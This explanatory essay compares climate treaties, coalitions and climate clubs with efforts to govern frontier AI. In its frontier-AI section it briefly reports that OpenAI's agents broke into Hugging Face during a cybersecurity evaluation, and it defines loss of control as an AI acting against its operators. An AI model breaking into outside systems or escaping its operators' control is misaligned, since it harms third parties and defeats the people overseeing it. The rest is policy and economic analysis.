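# Climate governance and AI governance compared: worldwide agreements and smaller coalitions

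## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

Climate governance is the set of treaties, institutions and national policies that governments have used for more than three decades to try to limit global warming. AI governance is a newer effort to gain the benefits of artificial intelligence while controlling its most dangerous uses and failures. Since about 2018, politicians, company heads and researchers have looked to climate institutions for models of how to govern AI across borders. Others see those institutions as a source of warnings.

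### The problem both fields share

Harm that begins in one country spreads to others, whoever acts against it bears the burden, and there is no world government to make anyone act. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the trouble in AI diplomacy to the lack of a world government. Without one, states cannot be sure what others intend or whether they will keep an agreement.

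In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the activity that caused it. For example, carbon dioxide from a coal plant in one country warms all the others, and the plant's customers rarely pay for the damage abroad. A *global public good* benefits all countries, and no country can be excluded from it. A stable climate is the usual example, since a country that did nothing to protect it benefits as much as one that did.

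That invites *free riding*, which means benefiting from others' efforts while contributing little or nothing, as when a country keeps its coal plants running while its neighbours close theirs. Suppose a country suffers a twentieth of the world's climate damage and spends $1 billion on emission cuts that prevent $3 billion of damage worldwide. The world gains $2 billion overall, but the country itself avoids only $150 million of damage and ends up $850 million worse off. Unless other countries cut emissions in return, it has a reason to wait.

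States can respond through a *worldwide agreement*, which is open to all states and meant to bind or include nearly all of them. The UN climate convention, described below, is one. A *coalition* is a group of states with limited membership that cooperates without waiting for the rest. The G7, a group of seven rich industrial democracies, did this in 2023 when it began its own talks on AI rules, the Hiroshima AI Process. A *club* is a coalition that reserves a benefit for its members or penalizes outsiders, so that states gain by joining. Countries that traded steel freely among themselves but taxed steel from any country without a carbon price would form a club.

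This vocabulary fits climate more clearly than it fits AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas treats AI governance as a collective action problem in a 2025 book, which Chesterman (2026) reviews at length in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. In such a problem, each party does better if all cooperate but may be tempted not to. Maas also sees a possible global public good in AI governance, mainly in common standards and restraints on bad actors.

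### The climate institutions

The parent treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Governments adopted it in 1992, and it took effect in 1994. It aims to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. According to the secretariat's page, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the treaty has 198 parties, and industrialised countries are to lead because most of the emissions came from them.

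The parties meet every year at the Conference of the Parties, or COP. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) records that the thirty-first, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without agreement on an overall pact, after the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels. A coalition did form inside the worldwide process. The same report records that around 80 countries at the meeting signed up to their own target of drawing 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

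Two further treaties build on the convention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set internationally negotiated, legally binding limits on developed countries' emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country instead writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* describes a five-year cycle in which the plans are supposed to grow more ambitious. The agreement is a treaty in international law, but according to a commentary in the legal library of the United Nations, countries have no obligation to achieve what their plans contain. Neither treaty has yet cut emissions enough to meet the convention's aim.

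The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research so that governments can argue from a common set of facts. It does not negotiate or enforce anything. The United Nations established it in 1988, and it has since produced six large assessment reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference run a similar process for AI. It describes the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to reduce climate change.

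The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and will leave the UN climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to two United Nations notices, both titled *United States of America* (2025, 2026). The World Resources Institute noted in its *Statement* (2026) that the presidential memorandum behind the second withdrawal covers 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC.

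### Frontier AI and the risks governments discuss

In AI governance, most of the worry concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training and running these models takes *compute*, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute appeals to people who want to regulate AI because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) sets out this argument and its weak point, which is that a trained model can spread without the chips used to train it.

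Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, gave a fairly typical list of dangers in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks. The most extreme danger was *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Sunak thought this unlikely and told listeners not to lose sleep over it.

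By 2026 the cyber risk, at least, had become concrete. Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could disrupt power grids and banking systems. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Resources*, the magazine of an American environmental-economics institute, expressed hope that policymakers would heed the warning. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Many people saw this as an early warning about autonomous AI, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate practitioner. Others replied that the testers had deliberately switched off the guardrails.

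Governments also discuss military use and economic disruption. They have held talks at the United Nations since 2014 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The essay in Resources raises the possibility that tens of millions of people, from truck drivers to accountants, could lose their jobs, but acknowledges that the scale is disputed.

These dangers have different causes and would need different remedies, which is why Roberts and colleagues describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems. This complicates the comparison, because the climate convention has one physical quantity to stabilise, the concentration of greenhouse gases, and AI governance has no equivalent.

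### How climate entered the AI debate

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" is older than ChatGPT. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, and that December France and Canada announced plans to create one on the IPCC's model. Miailhe (2018) argued for the panel in *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, saying that AI was as complex and uncertain as climate change and that a solid base of facts would give governments something to measure progress against. The mandate from the Prime Minister of Canada referred to a "global point of reference" for research on AI.

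The plan took a worldwide body as its model, but the Global Partnership on AI that launched in 2020 was a smaller coalition. *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, an article from the news service Science|Business, listed fifteen founding members, and China was not among them. Roberts and colleagues found that even in this smaller group, members made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful measures.

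The comparison returned in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to public attention. In September von der Leyen (2023), as president of the European Commission, praised the IPCC before the European Parliament and called for "a similar body for AI". UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted a new international body, and according to United Nations University's *Aligning AI and Climate Governance* he named the climate crisis and unchecked AI as the two matters most in need of international action. On 26 October Sunak proposed a global expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to publish a report on the state of AI science. A day later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out a more detailed plan in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven signatories included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

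All three proposals copied the scientific panel, and none included binding limits like Kyoto's. Suleyman and colleagues wrote that their panel would at first only find facts and should avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority. Such a panel is attractive because a government can join it without giving anything up, and companies may share information with it more readily than with a regulator. But it does not reduce free riding, because knowing the size of a danger does not change who bears the burden of reducing it.

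The proposal to create an IPCC for AI drew criticism from opposing sides. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, called it a bad idea and referred to the IPCC's "supposedly authoritative" reports. Participants in a technical workshop, reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), liked the IPCC's structure but thought it too cautious. Because the IPCC works by consensus, governments that prefer low estimates can pressure it, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of change. They expected AI companies and their home governments to apply the same pressure to an AI panel. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel on AI.

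In 2025 and 2026, people from climate and energy policy also began making the comparison, complaining that AI governance ignores lessons the climate field learned with great difficulty and has less time to relearn them. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists five mistakes of the climate movement, including writing China off too early and expecting a crisis to force governments to act. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to action in proportion to the problem, and the essay predicts no greater response to the Hugging Face break-in.

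Chesterman seems to hold the reverse, that major changes in world institutions require a crisis, as when the United Nations followed the Second World War and international nuclear oversight followed Hiroshima. Both positions can be true if a crisis is necessary for large change but not sufficient. In that case, waiting for an AI disaster would be a poor plan even for someone willing to accept the disaster, because the change might not follow.

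The Resources essay applies an argument from climate economics to AI, whereas other comparisons draw on climate institutions. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about climate change is itself a reason for strong policy, because a small chance of ruin can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The essay argues that this reasoning applies to AI with more urgency, because some experts think the worst AI outcomes could be only years away, while the worst climate outcomes are decades or centuries off. The argument doesn't require climate and AI diplomacy to be similar, only that AI pose a small but real risk of catastrophe. People who reject that premise will not find the parallel persuasive.

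### The nuclear comparison, and what an analogy can prove

People also compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and judges that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, could cause harm on a large scale, and are the subject of a contest between two great powers. The nuclear comparison is probably better than climate for questions about rivalry, secrecy and inspection. Climate is more useful for questions about how to keep nearly two hundred states of very unequal wealth in one agreement, and who should pay.

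Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is too different because it is software, private firms lead its development, and it has applications across the economy. Hatz replies that many uses of an analogy don't depend on close similarity, and this applies equally to the climate comparison. For example, an analogy can supply concepts. Nuclear strategists described "mutual assured destruction", in which each side holds back because an attack would bring its own ruin. Some AI researchers have adapted this idea, proposing that rivals could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening the infrastructure AI runs on.

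Analogies can also provide warnings. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage would probably meet a similar refusal. But because governments seriously discussed such a radical plan, it is easier to propose radical ones now.

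Prediction is harder. It requires arguing, roughly, that a feature of climate talks produced a certain result, and that AI talks share this feature and so will produce the same result. The causal claim about climate is the weak step, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that feature. For example, the climate record fits the claim that worldwide treaties are weak because everyone has to agree to them. It fits equally well with the view that cutting emissions was expensive and that a treaty of any size would have been weak. The first view implies that AI governance should avoid worldwide treaties, while on the second it matters much more how costly restraint in AI turns out to be.

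A second case can sometimes help us tell such explanations apart. Chesterman considers the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. It was also a worldwide agreement, so broad membership alone cannot have weakened the climate treaties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable substitutes for the harmful products, and money and technology for developing countries. We can look for each of these in AI. Chesterman thinks AI is worse placed than climate ever was, because the danger is moving faster and there is no scientific consensus about it.

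Comparisons are often made without this kind of checking. Maas, quoted by Chesterman, criticizes responses "grounded in shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives climate one row in a table of precedents, listing the convention, Kyoto and Paris, and draws the lesson that AI governance needs scientific support and regular updating. The row does not cover whether the treaties reduced emissions.

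## What has climate cooperation achieved, with every country and with fewer?

Emissions have kept rising since governments began negotiating climate treaties, though more slowly in the past decade. The world released greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual count, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Annual growth averaged 1.7% from 1990 to 2015, enough to raise emissions by about half, and has averaged 0.8% since 2016. The slowdown began around the time of the Paris Agreement, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether the agreement caused it.

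### Kyoto: binding targets for some

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets, which helped to keep the United States out. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound rich countries but set no limits for developing ones in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

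Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, then let them rise far above those levels. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave, saying that buying enough emission credits abroad to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The protocol's penalty for missing a target was that the country had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Canada's withdrawal took effect two weeks before the first period ended, so the penalty never applied.

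All 36 countries that participated fully in the Kyoto Protocol complied, though nine emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with credits (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen 2016). However, compliance is weak evidence that the protocol reduced emissions. Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries had targets measured from 1990, just before their heavy industry collapsed, so they could meet those targets without any climate policy.

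Economists disagree about how much the protocol reduced emissions. Maamoun (2019) built a statistical "no-Kyoto" scenario and found that countries with targets emitted about 7% less than they would have without the protocol. Almer and Winkler (2017) used a related method and found very little evidence of any reduction among the major emitters with targets. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) also found a 7% fall in domestic emissions, but the reduction disappeared when they included emissions from making the goods that these countries imported. This is a case of *leakage*, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply.

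Even the favourable estimate is small compared with the growth in emissions from countries without targets. Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020, which left the protocol limiting only about 15% of world emissions. The amendment that created the second period took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Copenhagen and the consensus rule

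Governments meant to replace Kyoto with a broader treaty at Copenhagen in 2009. This required consensus, which in UN practice means that no country formally objects. Substantive decisions in the climate talks need consensus by default, because the parties could not agree on what majority a vote should require. Each conference therefore applies the convention's draft rules of procedure without their rule on voting.

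When the Copenhagen talks were close to failure, President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the core of a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to list their own pledges and promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020. At the full conference, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, partly to its contents and partly because the deal had been made without them, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

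The small group's deal nevertheless survived. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with the accord, and the 2010 conference in Cancún put most of its contents into formal decisions. Bolivia objected again, but Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister chairing the conference, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the decisions adopted. In practice, then, a chair can override one isolated country, but probably not Saudi Arabia or a group of ten countries.

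### Paris: pledges without penalties

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept Copenhagen's approach of national pledges. Three procedures are meant to make the pledges collectively effective. Countries make new pledges every five years. They review their collective progress in a global stocktake, the first of which concluded in Dubai in 2023. They also report on their emissions and policies every two years in a common format, and outside experts review the reports. A committee looks into failures to report, but the agreement forbids it to punish countries. A country faces no penalty for missing its target and can leave the agreement with a year's notice.

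When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections pointed to 3–3.5°C of warming this century, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition projects 2.8°C on current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their latest pledges, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. The outlook on current policies has therefore improved by 0.2 to 0.7°C. This gain is worthwhile, but the world is still far from the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C, and UNEP now considers a breach of the 1.5°C limit unavoidable.

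The latest pledges fall far short of the emissions cuts needed. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, which requires emissions to fall 45% below 2025 levels by 2035. Delivering the new pledges in full would cut emissions by 11–15%. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

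Small changes from one year's projection to the next mean little. The 2025 report projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges, which was lower than this year's figure and 0.3°C lower than the previous year's. A third of that 0.3°C drop came from a change in UNEP's method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

### Did the agreement do it, or cheap solar?

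Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become so cheap that emissions growth would probably have slowed even without a treaty. Solar panel prices fell by about four-fifths between 2009 and 2015, before the Paris Agreement. German subsidies had created a large market, and Chinese factories had learned to supply it more cheaply. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. Battery prices fell by a similar proportion.

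Two observations suggest that the pledges themselves had little effect. First, according to UNEP's summary, solar and wind have grown faster since Paris than even the most optimistic forecasts. If pledges had been driving construction, we would expect countries to build roughly what they promised. Second, commenting on the 2026 report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj noted that countries on track for their pledges typically set targets much weaker than where current trends would take them (Rogelj, 2026). These countries would beat their targets anyway, so the targets do not restrain them.

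However, UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and some governments adopted those policies partly to have something to submit. An agreement among nearly all countries may also have persuaded investors that demand for clean energy would last, which would have lowered costs further. Nobody has found a convincing way to measure this effect, because almost every country joined and there is no comparison group. Under Kyoto, researchers could at least compare members that had targets with members that didn't.

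Cheap technology has not been enough either. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* reports that renewables produced more electricity than coal worldwide for the first time in 2025, yet projected warming has hardly changed in four years. Countries have mostly added clean power to a growing energy supply, and fossil fuel use has kept growing too. I can't tell from this evidence exactly how much of the improvement in projected warming is due to Paris, but most of it probably came from technology and from national policies that began before 2015.

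### Where the American withdrawals stand

The United States is now outside the Paris Agreement for the second time. Its first departure took effect in November 2020 and lasted only 107 days because President Biden could rejoin by sending the UN a letter.

The United States is due to leave the Paris Agreement's parent convention in February 2027, which will make it harder to return to the agreement. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval of membership in the convention would still count or whether a new two-thirds vote would be necessary.

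No treaty created the IPCC. Any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, and a country can leave without a notice period. In practice, withdrawal means that the United States stops sending delegates and money. American scientists can still contribute as authors if someone other than the US government nominates them.

None of these exits carried a penalty. UNEP estimated in 2025 that the US withdrawal from Paris and the reversal of American climate policies would together add about 0.1°C to projected warming, according to Inside Climate News. Most of that presumably comes from the policy reversal, which the government could have carried out without leaving the agreement.

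### What the last two conferences decided

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. Early drafts included it as an option, but it was then dropped. Negotiators relayed that states such as Saudi Arabia and Russia would not accept it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*. The measures that remained included a voluntary plan to curb fossil fuels and a goal of tripling finance for adaptation (preparing for the effects of warming), according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025). Governments also agreed on common indicators of progress in adaptation and made room to discuss trade for the first time (C2ES, *Key Negotiations & Related Outcomes of the UN Climate Conference*, 2026).

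The same dispute prevented an overall pact at COP31 in Antalya a year later. Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of these agreements moves the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief describes the outcomes on support for workers and for countries struck by disasters as fairly limited or procedural. Countries failed to agree on guidance for future pledges, the programme meant to speed up emission cuts, and how the talks should make decisions. All three go onto the next conference's agenda.

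Accounts differ on who was to blame. Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, who led the negotiations, recalled that the EU and others insisted on the fossil fuel wording while Saudi Arabia said "these words must be out". *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes him and a reply from the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, who argued that the text recalled the whole Dubai agreement and that oil producers had been willing to accept it. The Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries, blames the EU for threatening to walk out. Its report, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), relies heavily on unnamed sources but shows that many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite its weak language on finance.

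### Coalitions of the willing

Frustrated governments have also formed groups that can act without other countries' approval. Unlike the trade clubs that some economists propose, these coalitions have no penalties and offer few benefits exclusive to members.

The Global Methane Pledge is the largest of the smaller coalitions. The United States and the European Union launched it in 2021, and about 160 countries have joined. They aim to cut emissions of methane, a short-lived but powerful greenhouse gas, by 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. Members produce slightly more than half of the methane released by human activity, and China, India and Russia have not joined. UNEP calculated in 2025 that all the national plans submitted by then would, if carried out in full, lower methane emissions by about 8% by 2030. The pledge is now more than halfway through its term, and emissions have not visibly fallen.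 UNEP's 2026 summary shows them almost unchanged between 2024 and 2025.

Britain and Canada started the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2017 for governments willing to phase out coal power. About 60 national governments now belong, but China, which generates more than half of the world's coal power, and India do not. Jewell and colleagues (2019) estimated that the early closures promised by the first members would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Existing coal plants worldwide were on course to emit about 150 times as much. The members also tended to be richer, with older plants and less coal, so they had less to give up. Britain closed its last coal plant in 2024, but its government had announced the phase-out in 2015, two years before the alliance began.

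The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which Brazil launched at COP30, has a more impressive membership. In a compliance carbon market, companies must by law hold a permit for each tonne they emit. China, the EU, Britain and Canada were among the first to endorse the coalition. China and the EU alone account for roughly 35% of world emissions, though their markets cover only part of that. Members have promised to work towards common standards for measuring and accounting for carbon, but not to emit less, so the coalition has no emissions result to measure. It could matter later if it makes national markets easier to link.

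Colombia responded to the failure at Belém by organising a conference on the transition away from fossil fuels, co-hosted by the Netherlands, in Santa Marta in April 2026. The core of this group is the 24 countries that signed Colombia's declaration at COP30. They include Australia and Mexico but not the three largest emitters, China, the United States and India. It is too early for the group to have affected emissions. Its first test was a diplomatic one, at Antalya. Carbon Brief reports that growing coalitions of countries championed national and global roadmaps there but could not get the idea into the formal text.

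In these four cases, the coalitions that ask for something specific have attracted mainly countries that could do it cheaply, and the one that includes China asks for very little. The coalitions can still be useful, because members can share methods and show other countries that a coal phase-out is possible. However, researchers cannot yet clearly attribute an emissions reduction to any of them.

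### Is consensus to blame?

Critics of the UN process think the consensus rule explains much of its weakness. *How consensus became a veto on climate action* (2026), an article in Pakistan's Express Tribune, describes how one government, or a handful, can prevent adoption after years of negotiation. Negotiators know this, so they write drafts that the most reluctant country can accept. Vanuatu's climate minister complained at Antalya of a "small group of states" blocking everyone else. Panama announced that it would object to any decision that failed to reform the rules. It wanted a simple majority to suffice where consensus proves impossible, according to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP We Need #6*.

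In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to allow votes as a last resort. The Antalya conference set the proposal aside again on its first day in November 2026 (Goodfellow, *The COP we need*, 2026). After the collapse, former US vice-president Al Gore called for far-reaching reform, and the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, acknowledged there was room for it (Anka Haber, *COP31'in ardından BM iklim zirvelerinde reform çağrısı*, 2026).

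Antalya is an awkward example for the reformers, though, because the countries that used the veto in the final hours were the ambitious ones, and they might have lost a majority vote. They included Panama, Vanuatu, the Marshall Islands and the EU. The EU claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, but Chatterjee and Kung report that groups that together include more than 100 developing countries did not. If that is even roughly right, a majority could have adopted the pact without the words on fossil fuels, over the objections of the island states that have most to lose from warming.

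Defenders of the worldwide process value this protection and other benefits that a smaller group would struggle to provide. Nearly every country reports its emissions under common rules, which lets UNEP identify those falling short. The Dubai decision of 2023, which called on countries to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, carries weight because oil exporters accepted it too. The process also has a legal benefit, since the International Court of Justice relied partly on the climate treaties when it advised in 2025 that states have a duty to cooperate on climate change. Vanuatu, which led the campaign for that opinion, now cites it against the states that block agreement.

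The critics are probably right that consensus weakens the texts. It is much less certain that stronger texts would have lowered emissions, since a majority cannot make the countries it outvotes carry out a decision. The voluntary coalitions offer a partial test, because no reluctant government could water down their promises. If consensus had been the main obstacle, these coalitions should have done clearly better than the worldwide agreements. So far they have not, which suggests that the harder problem is the cost of cutting emissions and the temptation to leave that cost to others.

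## Why do free riders break agreements, and what can a club do about it?

Before governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, economists had explained why voluntary climate agreements would be weak. With no world government to enforce it, a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that treaties meeting this condition achieve little when many countries share a problem. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco) found that only a small number of countries would cooperate.

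### Why only three countries stay

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has published a simple version of the model, which it credits to Barrett. N identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth b to every country. Cutting q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each country's net benefit is bQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total of all countries' cuts.

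A country acting alone cuts emissions until the cost of the next unit, cq, equals the benefit to itself, b. It therefore cuts q = b/c, ignoring the benefit to everyone else. If k countries form a coalition and choose what is best for the group, each unit is worth kb to the members together, so each member cuts kb/c. Outsiders still cut b/c.

The total cut is then (k² + N − k) × b/c. In units of b²/c, a member pays k²/2 for its own cut, so its net benefit is N − k + k²/2. An outsider benefits equally from the total cut but pays only 1/2 for its own, so its net benefit is N − k + k² − 1/2.

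If a member leaves a coalition of k countries, it gets the payoff of an outsider beside a coalition of k − 1. Its gain from leaving is that payoff minus its payoff as a member, which equals (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. A member therefore stays only if (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which is true for k from 1 to 3. No coalition of more than three countries lasts, regardless of b, c or the number of countries in the world.

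With ten countries, the numbers are as follows.

| Members | Benefit to a member that stays | Benefit if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

Without cooperation, each of the ten countries gets a net benefit of 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each gets 50, but a country that then leaves gets 81.5. It saves 49.5 in costs and loses 18 in benefits, because the other nine keep cutting emissions nearly as much. Every member has the same incentive to leave, and the coalition shrinks to three. The ten countries then get a combined net benefit of 143, compared with 95 under no cooperation and 500 under full cooperation.

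The nine could threaten to abandon their own cuts if a country left, but nobody would have reason to believe them. Carrying out the threat would leave the leaver with 9.5 instead of 50, but it would also leave each of the nine with 9.5, when they could have 41.5 by continuing without the leaver. Barrett's paper reaches the same pessimistic conclusion with a second model, in which countries meet repeatedly and can renegotiate a punishment that hurts the punishers.

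The figure of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. FAO lists four versions of the model, in which the stable coalition ranges from no countries to all of them. However, when there are many countries, large coalitions form only if cooperation would add very little to what countries do anyway, which describes the Paris Agreement fairly well.

Members could also pay outsiders to join. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) show that such payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. Without it, a new member could take the money and leave, or an existing member could stop paying once others had joined.

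A penalty changes the calculation more directly. If outsiders in the ten-country example had to pay 31.5, a country that left the full coalition would get 81.5 − 31.5 = 50, the same as if it stayed. Any larger penalty would keep all ten countries in, so none of them would have to pay it.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2015) proposed using trade to penalize countries that stay outside the club. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, which each could impose through a tax or tradable permits. They would also put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. Some proposals for AI would use access to advanced chips instead of trade.

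Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus thought this would put too little pressure on outsiders, because most emissions come from things that are never exported. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal plants. A flat tariff is cruder, but it applies to everything a country exports to the club.

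Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, he searched by computer for a club that no region or group of regions would want to leave or join. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or slightly more was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, and with lower tariffs the club achieved very little.

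The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises much faster than the price, while the harm from the tariff stays the same. If every region took part, a price of $50 would cut emissions by 36% and a price of $100 by 72%. The club can therefore support a substantial cut in emissions, but not the near-elimination that governments now say they want, unless clean technology becomes cheaper.

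Nordhaus calculates whether the United States gains by joining a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, assuming that all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, it is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, but with a 4% tariff it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of the difference, $36.7 billion comes from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders and only $15.6 billion from avoiding the tariff. Without the gain from taxing imports, the United States would still be better off joining, but by only $7.4 billion a year.

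He also tested the Kyoto Protocol by starting the model with the original countries that had binding targets and setting no tariff. The group fell apart in every simulation. That is consistent with what happened, but the model includes only economic interests. It omits other reasons a government might join, such as voters' wishes or keeping an ally's goodwill.

The 2015 model has a single period, so it cannot show how a club would cope with a carbon price that rises over decades. Nordhaus extended it to many periods in *Climate Club Futures*, which became *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021). The later work combines the club with rapid progress in clean technology and concludes that neither alone would meet the most ambitious climate goals. This fits the earlier result, because cheaper technology lowers the cost of membership and a modest tariff can then support deeper cuts.

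### The European Union's border charge

The largest real measure of this kind is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). It took full effect in January 2026, after a period in which importers only had to report emissions. The EU used to give heavy industry many of its carbon market permits for free, so that these companies could compete with producers in countries with lower carbon costs. The EU created the border charge to replace the free permits (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*).

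The charge covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). If a foreign mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and an EU permit costs €80, the importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the mill has paid its own government €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes only €100. The charge starts below these full amounts because the original law withdraws the free permits gradually until 2034.

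On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to add 417 products, made largely of steel and aluminium, to the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism from 2028. Carbon costs make up a substantial part of these products' prices, and imports have at least a tenth of the EU market for them. The deal would raise the value of imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Both sides still have to adopt it formally.

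CBAM is closer to the carbon-content tax that Nordhaus rejected than to his flat tariff. It applies only to certain goods sold in Europe, so it does not charge for emissions from a coal plant that supplies Indian homes. Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the policy's purpose as preventing leakage and promoting decarbonisation worldwide. CBAM is a domestic policy with effects abroad, and it does not offer penalised countries a club to join.

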